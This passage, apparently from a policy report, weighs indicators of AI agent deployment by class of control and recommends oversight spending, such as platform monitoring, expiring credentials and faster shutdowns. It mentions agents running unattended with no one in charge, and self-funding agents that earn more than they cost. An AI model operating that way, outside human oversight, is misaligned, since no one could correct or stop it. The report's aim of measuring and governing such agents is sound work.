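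### How the other signs could mislead

Platforms tend to report how many people have set up an agent, which is always higher than the number who use it. Meta's statement that a quarter of Muse's owners use it on a given day is unusually helpful. A monthly figure would be more helpful, because an active agent is defined by monthly use.

Requiring ten unconnected buyers makes payments harder to fake but doesn't show who keeps the money. A company could own all 10,000 services, which would make them organization-controlled. Cloudflare Radar's *AI Insights* tracks how many of the 200,000 most popular domains support agent standards such as x402. This count will show whether websites are preparing for agent payments, but not whether anyone is paying.

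A rise in tokens from open-weight models could come entirely from large hosts. The relevant figure is the share generated on private machines, which nobody can measure directly. Sales of computers with enough memory to run a large model might be the best substitute.

Reported unsanctioned use can rise because firms search better, even if actual use hasn't grown. A firm that scans its network for the first time may find hundreds of agents that have been there for a year. UD's *What Is AI Agent Sprawl?* (2026) cites a survey by the software vendor Gravitee in which only 14.4% of respondents reported full security approval for their agents. Agents without full approval aren't necessarily unsanctioned, because a manager may have approved them before the security team finished its review.

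Benchmarks of freelance work give early warning about earnings because they measure ability before anyone builds a business on it. They could also give a false alarm, because prices for this work may fall before any agent has covered its costs. An agent's net income from unconnected buyers would be much stronger evidence.

The percentage of incidents that investigators can't trace to an operator is a late sign, but it is directly about harm. Companies sometimes disclose their own incidents, which adds cases with a known operator, while victims of small frauds may never report them. The percentage could also fall because investigators got better at tracing operators, even if more agents were running without supervision.

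Old installations are ambiguous because a careful owner may deliberately avoid updates, and a machine may respond to a scan while its agent is idle. A researcher could reduce the problem by counting only installations that still send requests to a model or post publicly.

### What to fund first

With the invented harm weights from the earlier coverage example (1 for an organization-controlled agent, 3 for an unsanctioned or personal one and 20 for one with nobody in charge), the central estimate for 2028 gives these shares of expected harm:

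| Class | If a platform agent does 3 units of harm | If it does 1 unit |
|---|---|---|
| Organization-controlled | 14% | 21% |
| Unsanctioned workplace | 11% | 16% |
| Personal, on a consumer platform | 50% | 25% |
| Personal, self-run | 3% | 4% |
| Unattended | 22% | 33% |

In the middle column, the first money should go to checking how well platforms monitor their agents, because this could address half of the harm through a handful of companies. If the platforms already monitor well enough that their agents cause no more harm than a company's, the largest share of the harm would come from unattended agents, which are only 3% of all agents. It would therefore be worth funding a study of how much harm platform agents do before funding either program.

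Several changes in the mix should then move money from one measure to another:

| Change | What to fund first |
|---|---|
| One platform's personal agent passes 100 million monthly users | Outside inspection of the platform's monitoring, and safe default spending limits |
| Employers find that over 30% of their agents are unapproved | Tools that find agents, and faster approval for useful ones |
| Self-run agents on open-weight models multiply | Removing dangerous material before release, and evidence checks at banks and pharmacies |
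| Unattended agents pass 5% of the total | Credentials that expire unless a person renews them |
| Thousands of agents earn more than they cost | Faster shutdowns by hosts and freezes by payment services |
| A fifth of agent sessions carry a verified identity | Helping important services to require one, with a way for hobbyists to get it |

Gartner warns that employers who only block agents will push their staff to use hidden ones. Gartner sells help with the alternative to blocking alone, but the history of phones and cloud services at work supports the warning.

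Whether a fall in organizations' share is a reason to move money depends on its cause. If the share fell from 39% to 30% because another 180 million people signed up for Muse, the platforms' own controls would cover nearly all of the change. If it fell that far because people were running agents at home on downloaded models, those controls would cover none of it, and the work that must be done before a model's release would become urgent.

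Expiring credentials are worth funding early under almost any split between organization-controlled and independent agents. A company can require them for its own agents, and a bank or an email provider can require them for everyone else's. When the credentials expire, a forgotten agent loses access to the account, and no one has to find its owner. A careful owner can renew them in a few minutes a year.
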